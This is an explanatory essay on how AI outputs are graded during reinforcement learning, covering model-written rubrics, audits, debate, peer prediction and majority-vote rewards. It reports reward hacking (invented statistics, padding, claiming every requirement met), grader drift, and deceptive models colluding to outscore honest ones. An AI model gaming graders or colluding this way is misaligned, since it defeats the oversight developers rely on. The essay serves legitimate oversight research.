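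On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with an answer key, the full MetaRubric method raised accuracy by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over ordinary GRPO with a fixed grader. Variants of GRPO that change the training procedure instead of the grading came close, with the best of them trailing MetaRubric by 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points with the three models. One variant beat it on a hard subset of HealthBench. Removing only the evidence checks lowered MetaRubric's score by 1.2 points on that subset and by 2.6 on questions about dental X-rays. Each figure comes from one training run, so these scores are weaker evidence that MetaRubric solves the problem than the deletion test is that the problem exists.

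### Rubrics that go stale

Even a perfectly applied rubric can stop being useful once all the answers to a question meet the same criteria and earn identical rewards. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained one model to write both answers and rubrics, switching between the two on a fixed schedule. Despite this regular retraining, the share of groups of answers to the same question with identical rewards rose from 29% at step 800 to 44% by step 1,000.

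When a group of answers all receive the same reward, the answers may be alike, or they may differ in ways the rubric doesn't capture. Chen and colleagues separate these cases by measuring how much the answers vary in wording and meaning. They skip groups of similar answers and use groups of varied answers with nearly equal rewards to train new rubrics.

A model can add new rubric criteria by comparing answers during training. Suppose two warfarin replies both earn full marks, but one also warns that some cold remedies contain ibuprofen. The model can add a criterion for that warning. If the other reply says that 8 grams of paracetamol a day is safe, the model can add that claim as a pitfall. This partly answers Sadler's objection that no list anticipates every merit and fault, but only if the model detects the difference and evaluates it correctly. Other researchers use the best answers to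 revise rubrics, because scoring errors among those answers do the most damage when training favours the highest scores.

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these ideas on the same model, Qwen3-4B. One method in the comparison is adapted from Dr Tulu, a system trained to write research reports. This method adds criteria based on the model's current answers and drops criteria that no longer distinguish between them. Another method writes a new rubric for each pair of answers. Three models judged the final quality. The table also shows the rate of shortcuts, such as inventing statistics or claiming to meet every requirement. For roleplay, this rate is per conversation turn.

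| Training reward | Writing quality | Writing shortcuts | Roleplay quality | Roleplay shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| Fixed rubric for each task | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| Fixed rubric for each question | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| Criteria added as in Dr Tulu | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| New rubric for each pair | 56.4 | 10.1% | 58.6 | 8.8% |
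| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

Updating only the criteria led to fewer shortcuts in writing than fixed rubrics did, but shortcuts stayed above their original level. It didn't help in roleplay. The Dr Tulu method might do better on the research reports it was designed for.

EvoRS can also change how it combines criterion scores into a reward. If an answer scores .8 on each of six criteria and 0 on a new one for unsupported statistics, its average is still .69. If the fault instead multiplies the average of the other six by .4, the reward drops to .32. Li and colleagues compared scoring methods on 20 answers with invented authority. The answers averaged .958 with a checklist, .709 with ordinary quality scores, and .423 with a method that deducts points for faults.

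Every five training steps, an AI agent based on GPT-5.4 studies recent answers and how they were scored, then proposes several small changes to the scoring. The software scores the same answers with the current and proposed versions, and keeps the current one unless a proposal is clearly better. At step 15 of a writing run, for example, the agent added a penalty for padding and template text. At step 50 it tried to tighten the penalty, but the change was rejected because it made the rewards too similar.

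Judges preferred EvoRS to the fixed question-specific rubrics in 145 of 194 matched roleplay conversations. On writing, the two were nearly even, with EvoRS winning 502 comparisons and losing 463. Each training step took about 21% longer with EvoRS than with the fixed rubrics. A model estimated the shortcut rates, but people who labelled 60 outputs agreed with two such models about 90% of the time.

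### What stops a self-revising grader from drifting

If a grader learns from the answers of the model being trained, both could drift in the same direction. Chen and colleagues' method seems most exposed to this because it uses no outside labels. It takes the answers that the old rubric scored highest and lowest, and rewards new rubrics for separating them further in the same direction. Suppose the old rubric gave a padded reply .71 and a plain one .70. A new rubric that gives them .80 and .70 gets the maximum reward, and one that gives them .70 and .80 gets the minimum. This turns the old rubric's slight and perhaps accidental preference for padding into a strong one.

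In their experiments this didn't visibly harm the model, which beat the best fixed schedule on all eight tests. But those tests covered areas such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge, where padding doesn't make a wrong answer right. A preference for padding could do more harm in advice or essays.

EvoRS has stronger safeguards. The agent can make only certain kinds of edit, and the software rejects a change that noticeably worsens any of several diagnostic scores. When the software could not reject changes, roleplay quality fell by 1.8 points and shortcuts rose to 8.0%, more than in the original model, although shortcuts in writing fell slightly. However, the software compares each version only with the one before it. It allows a diagnostic score to fall by almost .05 in one revision, so ten revisions could lower it by almost .5. The diagnostics also mostly measure how the grader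 behaves, such as whether it distinguishes between answers, and include no human grades.

MetaRubric can clarify the wording of the original rubric's criteria but can't change what they require. Each revision must also bring the grader's verdicts closer to a reference panel's on answers set aside for this purpose. Even within these limits, the method revised 45% of the 10,448 HealthBench criteria in one run. But it can't add anything the original rubric omitted, so a developer has to choose between limiting how far the grader can drift and letting it cover new faults.

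Using the final version of a revised grader from the start of training gave poor results in two tests. Li and colleagues tried it for roleplay, and the model scored 60.6, slightly below the untrained one. When Fan and Yoon did the same on hard HealthBench questions, the model scored 9.0, below the 10.6 from ordinary training with the original rubric. Criteria that correct a fault that appears late in training may do little for a model that hasn't developed it yet. A revised grader that worked well in one run therefore needs to be tested again before the next.

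### Graders that prefer machine prose

Expert writing can serve as an outside standard. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes how Meta researchers removed an abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from a published computer-science paper and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 were both the writers and the judges. The judges preferred the AI's section to the expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing. The AI's section scored higher every time when the grading used rubrics generated by GPT-5.6.

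Some published abstracts are poor and a model may improve on them, so these figures aren't error rates. But a 100% win rate is hard to believe. The Meta researchers found that their initial rubrics rewarded breadth and smooth prose and penalized deliberate omissions.

One group of researchers revises the instructions for writing rubrics until sections written by experts score higher than the model's. In a preliminary test with 52 sections, the experts' average lead on papers held out for validation rose from −4.2 to +2.76 over seven rounds. They then train a model on the new rubrics, look for weaknesses in its writing, and revise the rubrics again.

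After this training, Qwen3.5-27B scored 9.60 on paper sections, on a scale where the human originals get 10. Its score on stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2. On Wikipedia articles it reached only 4.0, while GPT-5.6, without this training, scored 7.9. The method itself produced the rubrics behind all these scores. Such a rubric could reward any feature that distinguishes expert writing, even one unrelated to quality, and the trained model would then learn to imitate it.

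People made only 38 judgments, all comparing the trained model with its untrained version. The researchers, reading sections written for their own papers, preferred the trained model in 16 of 18 judgments, and readers of stories preferred it in 19 of 20. This is convincing evidence that the training improved the model, but people didn't compare its writing with that of an expert or a leading model. The judgments can't establish one researcher's claim on X that they had solved the problem of AI slop.

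### Knowing when to stop

If a developer can't prevent reward hacking, stopping training early limits the damage. The training reward is useless for deciding when to stop. In all four runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, it was highest at or near the end, even in runs where the reference panel's scores had peaked midway.

They propose a signal that needs no other grader, the self-internalization gap. The developer gives the model a question together with its rubric and has it write ten answers, then computes how probable the model finds each answer with the rubric in view and without it:

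gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The average is over tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. If the average is −0.90 without the rubric and −0.80 with it, the gap is −0.10. As the gap approaches zero, the model writes much the same without the rubric as it would with it. If the gap stops closing while the reward keeps rising, the model is probably gaining reward in some other way.

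Within each run, the gap measured on 300 questions had a correlation of .91 to .97 with the panel's scores. Correlations this high are partly expected, because both figures rise as training begins to work. The timing of the peaks is more informative. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, and under both weak graders the gap peaked in mid-training. But 100 steps is more than a fifth of a 450-step run, so the gap gives only a rough idea of when to stop training.

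The gap also can't detect a bad rubric, because a model that gets better at following an incomplete rubric will still score well on this measure. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept improving to the end, even though judges without the rubric mostly preferred the original model.

A held-out grader, which plays no part in training, can reveal other problems. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini as graders, the reward rose while the scores from three stronger models fell. Held-out graders should come from different companies and should score answers both with and without the rubric, which helps distinguish a faulty grader from a faulty rubric. A developer who uses one held-out grader's scores to choose among many checkpoints will tend to pick one that this grader overrates, so the final test needs different graders.

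### A worked audit

The table gives one possible plan for a developer who wants to train a model on medical questions like the one about ibuprofen, using a model grader and model-written rubrics. Automated checks can run throughout, but some of the evidence has to come from doctors. The sample sizes assume a 95% confidence level and an 80% chance of detecting the stated change or preference.

| Stage | What the doctors do | Grades | What this can show |
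|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Mark 280 criteria as met or unmet, two doctors each and a third if they disagree | About 623 | The grader's false-positive rate, within 5 points |
| Before | Check 100 answers with the required content deleted | 100 | Whether the deletions were complete |
| Before | Read 50 answers written to exploit the rubric | 50 | Any weakness that affects at least 6% of questions |
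| During | Check 100 newly credited criteria at each of four checkpoints | 400 | A rise in wrong credit from 20% to 38% |
| After | Compare 194 pairs of answers without the rubric | 194 | A 60% preference for either model |

The first row follows from the usual margin of error for a rate p measured on n cases:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the original model meets about 30% of the criteria, about 196 of the 280 verdicts will be on unmet criteria. If the grader wrongly credits 15% of those, the audit can estimate its false-positive rate to within 5 points. The remaining 84 verdicts give the false-negative rate to within about 9 points. Halving either margin would take four times as many verdicts. Each verdict should come from a different answer, because errors on the same answer tend to occur together. If the doctors disagree as often as those in HealthBench, a third doctor has to settle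 about 63 cases. Even then, some of the errors the audit attributes to the grader will be the doctors' own.

Before training, the developer also runs the deletion test and changes one fact in some questions to see whether the grader's verdicts change when they should. To produce the 50 hostile answers, a strong model reads the rubric and writes whatever will score highest. A doctor then decides whether any high-scoring answer is worse than an honest one. If a weakness affects 6% of questions, 50 answers have about a 95% chance of including at least one case.

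During training, the software can record answer length, the share of groups with identical rewards, the self-internalization gap and the held-out scores every 25 steps. The doctors look only at criteria that the grader has begun to credit since the previous check. Detecting a rise in wrong credit from 39% to 65%, as in the weak-grader medical run, would take 57 cases at each checkpoint. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take 293. The developer should decide in advance what rise will stop the run, since it will be tempting to explain away a warning while the reward is still improving.

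Afterwards, each of the 194 comparisons uses a new question and one doctor, who doesn't know which model wrote which answer. Extra questions are more useful here than extra doctors on the same question. If the true preference is 70%, 47 comparisons are enough, but a 55% preference would take 783. The doctors should also mark any dangerous advice, whichever answer they prefer. Even if they find none in 194 answers from the trained model, the true rate could still be about 1.5%.

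The plan takes about 1,370 grades, while a training run can use millions. If the grader changes version, the developer can rerun it on the same 280 criteria, much as Sunkavalli reused essays to detect a change in severity. A self-revising grader needs this check after every revision, and its grades should be compared with the doctors' verdicts, not just with the previous version's. The 400 verdicts from training should join the set as they come in, because the original answers won't contain tricks the model learns later. The agent that revises the grader must not have access to any of these verdicts.

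## Grading work that exceeds the grader's knowledge

The audit works because doctors know that skipping warfarin is dangerous. For some work, no grader has the knowledge needed. A model might propose a reason why a drug fails in some patients, and there may not yet be anyone who can tell whether the explanation is good. More often, a few people could tell, but they can grade only a tiny share of the answers that training requires.

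### Testing a method with hidden answers

Researchers can still test a method of grading such work by picking questions whose answers they know, hiding those answers from the grader, and measuring whether the method brings the grader closer to them. For example, people without medical training could grade the warfarin replies with a model's help, without seeing the doctors' verdicts. Researchers sometimes call this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the grader's and the experts'. In an early example, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. The people did better with the chatbot than either they or the chatbot did alone.

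Graders who use the method should outperform both unaided graders and graders who accept whatever the model says. The model should sometimes argue for a wrong answer. If it is right 95% of the time and never deliberately misleads graders, those who accept all its answers will appear to grade very well.

A grading method that succeeds on test questions with answer keys may fail on work that nobody can check, because whatever made it succeed may be missing from that work. Questions have answer keys because somebody settled them, often with a short argument or a passage in a document that a layperson can follow once someone points to it. An open question may have no such argument or passage. The model in the test also usually hasn't been trained to score well under the method, so it hasn't had the chance to learn which of the method's errors it can exploit.

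More tests can make the premise more plausible without proving it. If the benefit holds as the gap between model and grader widens, and appears in law and history as well as mathematics, it is more likely to hold just beyond the cases tested. Unpublished results make especially good test questions because neither the model nor the grader can have seen them.

### Critiques and debate

A model can help a grader by pointing out flaws in the work. The grader then only has to check each alleged flaw, which is often easier than finding it. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). People had planted misleading flaws in some of the summaries, so the researchers knew what a good grader should find. Graders who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. However, models sometimes could tell that an answer was poor but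 didn't give the reason in a critique.

Critiques can be wrong too. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI trained a model to find bugs in code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also invented some. People working with the model invented fewer than the model alone, but this protection depends on the person being able to check the critique. A lay grader can read a packet to confirm that a reply about warfarin omitted cold remedies containing ibuprofen, but can't easily check a claim that the reply is wrong about how the two drugs interact in the liver.

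In debate, two models defend opposing answers and a less informed judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one. Each debater has a reason to look for the other's false claims, so the judge needs to follow only the points they dispute.

The best-known experiment is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues. The debaters had read a story that the judges had not, though software confirmed whether each quotation was genuine. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. Model judges picked it 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without.

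Debate may help less with open questions, which may lack short evidence like a genuine quotation from a hidden story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), from Google DeepMind, supports this worry. Debate helped when the judge lacked a text that the debaters had, but results were mixed when the judge had all the information and was only worse at reasoning than the debaters. Grading beyond the grader's knowledge is often more like the second situation. All these experiments used models that are now old, and current ones may be better both at finding flaws and at hiding them.

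### Paying graders for informative reports

Critiques and debate require a grader who can recognize a good argument. Peer prediction rewards each grader according to how their report relates to other graders' reports, so no one has to know who is right.

Simply paying graders for agreeing with each other fails. Suppose lay graders compare the warfarin replies with a drug leaflet and call each reply "flawed" or "sound". 20% of the replies are dangerous. A grader notices a problem in 60% of the dangerous replies and wrongly suspects a problem in 10% of the rest. Each grader sees a problem in 20% of all replies (.2 × .6 + .8 × .1), and two graders working independently both see a problem in 8% (.2 × .6² + .8 × .1²).

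The probability that a colleague has seen a problem is 40% (.08/.20) if the grader has seen one and 15% (.12/.80) if the grader has not. If graders earn a point for agreement, even one who finds a dangerous sentence does better to say "sound", which will match an honest colleague 60% of the time. If everyone says "sound" to every reply, everyone earns the full point without reading anything.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, pay a grader for how well the report predicts a colleague's report. A common form of the payment is

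pay = log(P(colleague's report, given this report) / P(colleague's report))

If both graders say "flawed", each scores log(.40/.20), or +.69. If both say "sound", each scores log(.85/.80), or +.06, because a second "sound" was already likely. If they differ, each scores log(.60/.80), or −.29. The table gives a grader's average score when the colleague is honest.

| What the grader saw | Report | Payment for agreement | Peer-prediction payment |
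|---|---|---|---|
| A problem | Flawed | .40 | +.105 |
| A problem | Sound | .60 | −.079 |
| No problem | Flawed | .15 | −.141 |
| No problem | Sound | .85 | +.008 |

Honest reports now score highest in both cases, but only if the other graders are honest too. If everyone says "sound" and the organizer keeps using these probabilities, each grader scores .06 per reply, about twice the honest average of .028. One fix is to estimate the probabilities from the reports themselves. If every report is "sound", one report then predicts nothing about another, so each scores log(1/1), or zero.

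Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) describes a scoring method that an organizer can use without knowing the probabilities. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns more when it is more common than predicted. If graders predict on average that 10% will say "flawed" and 20% do, that answer earns log 2. The method works because someone who has seen a problem expects more colleagues to have seen one than someone who hasn't does.

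Graders can earn any of these payments by reporting a feature they all notice, even if it has nothing to do with quality. Suppose they agree among themselves to say "flawed" whenever a reply is longer than average. Everyone can judge length perfectly, so if half of the replies are long, each report predicts every other and earns log 2, or 0.69. That is 25 times the average for honest reports in the example, even though the verdicts have nothing to do with safety.

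### Peer prediction among language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to models that answer questions. A small model estimates how probable one model's answer is, first without seeing another model's answer and then after reading it. The second model's score is the gain:

score of A = log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

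The small model only has to predict text. It never says which answer is right.

In their hidden-answer tests, they collected 37,079 questions with answer keys and used the keys only to measure accuracy. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then on pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction. The second round restored most of the accuracy lost in the first, even though the small model used for peer prediction had only 0.135 billion parameters. Training on direct verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter judge restored less.

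Peer prediction often worked better when the small model was much weaker than the models it scored. A weak model can't solve the question itself, so it relies more on the other answer, and a misleading answer hurts its prediction more. The next table shows how well each method's scores correlated with whether an answer was correct.

| Size of the scoring model (billions of parameters) | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
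|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | .10 | .04 |
| 0.5 | .19 | −.02 |
| 1 | .05 | .12 |
| 3 | −.04 | .19 |
| 7 | −.16 | .24 |

With the largest scoring model, peer prediction gave wrong answers slightly higher scores on average than right ones. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to the right-or-wrong labels, which limit how high a correlation can go. But a normally distributed score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would correlate at about .8 with correctness if half the answers were right, and the limit can't make a correlation negative. The scores seem too weakly related to correctness to grade single answers, but averages over many answers can still be useful.

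Those averages also track accuracy better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between models' average scores and their accuracy was .80 in mathematics and .82 in biology, but .02 in the humanities and −.56 in general knowledge. This weakens the case for extending the method from hidden-answer tests to open-ended work, because it did best in subjects where answers are easiest to settle.

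Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by being the only one to lie, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. The proof covers participants who either report their own answer or distort it, so it doesn't rule out rewards for a shared feature such as length, and it doesn't cover collusion. When two or three of the four models were deceptive and the scoring model had 7 billion parameters, the deceptive models received higher rewards than the honest ones. With a much smaller scoring model, the honest models mostly still received higher rewards.

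### When the model's own consensus is the reward

A developer without an answer key can also use the model's most common answer as the key. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on questions from a 2024 American mathematics competition raised its score on those same questions from 12.9% to 40.2%.

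Some of the gain may come from questions that were already in the Qwen model's training data. Other models improved too, but less. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0% on the same competition, though one Mistral model fell from 0.8% to zero.

Voting works at first because a model's wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of training, only 37% of the majority answers in that research were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct. If 16 answers are all wrong and the most common one has three votes, the other 13 correctly get no reward.

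That 92% is less reassuring than it looks because training most strongly reinforces the few answers that are wrongly rewarded. In this example, the three wrong answers that get the reward have an advantage of +2.08, while the other 13 answers have −0.48. The same wrong answer will probably get more votes in the next round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the vote each round.

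He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where the cycle leads. Let p be the probability of the majority answer. If training on that answer ran to completion, the new probability would be

p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Here β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its previous version. The formula multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor whether the answer is right or wrong. When β is 1, one update raises the probability of a majority answer from 40% to 64%, and a second raises it to 83%. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction, so as long as the majority answer stays the same, the model ends up giving it every time.

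A small Qwen model trained on about 17,000 problems at first did as well when rewarded by majority vote as when rewarded by an answer key. Then the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The researchers tuned four training settings and tried five rewards based on agreement or confidence, but nearly every run eventually deteriorated. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, and rewarding low uncertainty produced repetitive ones. An earlier paper, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), also found that results were at first comparable to training with an answer key, but that the model later optimized consistency instead of correctness.

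When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, its usual answer changed between right and wrong on only three. On the rest, the model became more certain. Consensus rewards therefore seem to strengthen what a model already tends to do, which helps only where its confidence is a good guide to whether it is right.

Small sets of problems were safer. Training on 32 or 128 problems didn't cause collapse within 600 steps, while training on 512 or more did. Training on 32 problems improved the model's results on other tests even when nearly every majority answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that a small set changes the model too little to damage its general ability.

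A developer can't detect the collapse by watching the reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which the share of right answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose. Average accuracy can also hide damage. In another study, it stayed level or rose while models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't solve before. He et al. propose using the time until collapse to predict how well a model will respond to ordinary training. They say this needs no answer key, but they define collapse by comparing the rewards with the correct ones, which requires a key. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that developers need evidence from outside the learning loop.

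Essays and advice rarely have a single answer that could be chosen by majority vote. The nearest equivalent is to have a closely related model assign the reward to the model in training but, as with voting, a shared mistake would look like agreement.

### A few outside checks

A small amount of outside evidence can prevent much of the damage. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) picks one answer by vote, then uses Lean, a formal proof checker, to try to verify it. If the proof succeeds, every matching answer earns the reward. If it fails, a fallback slightly penalizes the majority answer and spreads small rewards and penalties over the others according to their popularity. The table gives average scores on nine tests.

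| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Proved majority, with the fallback | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Proved majority, otherwise nothing | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Majority vote alone | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proved majority, otherwise the unproved majority | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |

One proof attempt per question was enough to match the answer key. Software had to translate each problem into Lean, and only 84.5% of the answers that passed the check were right.

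The last two rows suggest that a lead of one or two points elsewhere in the table may mean little. The researchers attribute the poor results in the bottom row to rewarding an unproved majority, which they say speeds up collapse. But as they describe the two rewards, both give a point to every answer that matches the majority, whether or not Lean proves it. If that description is accurate, the gaps of up to seven points between the two rows come from chance or from some difference in how the researchers ran them.

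Where no proof checker exists, a developer can buy correct answers to some of the questions. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) bought answers to 20% of the mathematics problems. Their method uses signals such as the split of votes and the length of answers to predict which majority answers are reliable. It trains on those, buys correct answers to the problems where a correction would change the advantages most, and discards the rest.

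An expert's time is best spent on questions where the model is sometimes right but its most common answer is wrong. Suppose seven of 16 answers agree on a wrong result and five are right. The distance between the true advantages and those from the vote (the square root of the summed squared differences) is then 7.1. The distance is 4 if the most common answer is wrong and no answer is right, and zero if the most common answer is right.

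With Qwen3-8B, this method averaged 43.6% on six competition-style tests, close to the 44.6% from training with every correct answer. Training on majority votes alone gave 36.5%, and buying answers for a random 20% of problems while using votes for the rest gave 35.5%. Much of the method's benefit seems to come from not training on doubtful answers, rather than from better choices of which answers to buy. The random version did better when the researchers removed the majority votes. Choosing which answers to buy using a perfect measure of their value, but keeping all the remaining votes, reached only 39.5%.

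Even poor evidence can help if it is independent of the vote. Gupta and Joshi describe a checking tool whose approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time. Using the tool to weight votes beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, but using it to discard votes made results worse.

For open-ended work, the outside check would come from experts, whose time is scarce. A developer could have a model grader score all the warfarin replies, ask doctors about the ones where a mistake would change training most, and leave out uncertain cases that the doctors have no time for. None of these studies tested this approach. Two doctors may disagree about a reply, whereas an expert in mathematics can give a definite answer. The selection method could also miss the errors that matter most, because a model can be confidently and consistently wrong, so doctors should also always check a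 few randomly chosen replies.

### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate. The company had used similar ratings in an earlier report on how people use Claude (Anthropic, 2026), for which Claude answered questions about anonymized transcripts, including how much autonomy Claude had and whether it succeeded.

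Researchers on a project could check this estimate, because they usually know who proposed an experiment and who decided to drop it, though they can't review everything. They would first have to agree on what "leading" means. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in a typical coding session, people make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. A rater who counts decisions about how to do the work will report that Claude leads a much higher share of it.

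Suppose each piece of work gets a yes-or-no rating. If the rater wrongly credits Claude with a share a of human-led work and misses a share b of Claude-led work, the true share is

true share = (rated share − a) / (1 − a − b)

If *a* is 1% and *b* is 20%, a rating of 26% means Claude really led about 32%. If both are 10%, it means Claude led 20%. If the same rater and definition applied in both months, *a* can't have been much above 1% in February, because the total that month would have been higher. But *a* could have risen since, for instance if Claude now writes more plans that sound like its own decisions when a person had already made them.

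To measure a and b, Anthropic could draw a random sample of work, ask the people involved who led it, and have outsiders judge the same records without seeing the model's ratings. About 460 human-led cases would be enough to estimate a false-positive rate near 5% to within two percentage points. Anthropic could also alter some records so that a person, not Claude, proposes the key idea, and see whether the ratings change. Rescoring February's records with the August rater would show whether part of the growth came from a new version of the rater. Checking whether several Claude models agree would be much less informative, because related graders share errors.

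Other figures from the company give only a rough check on the estimate. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. That fits the estimate, since research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74) if 26% of the work took no human time and the rest were unchanged. It also fits a much lower or higher share, because Claude also speeds up work that people lead.

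It is harder to judge whether the research that Claude leads is any good. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research. It reports that Claude "matched the human's judgment" 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, but also that the experiment tested whether Claude could choose better than the human. If the figures measure agreement, a model would lose points whenever it was right and the researchers were wrong. If they measure how often Claude's choice was better, someone had to decide which was better, and that grader needs validating too. Anthropic could settle some of these cases by carrying out both steps and comparing the results, though each case would require an extra experiment.
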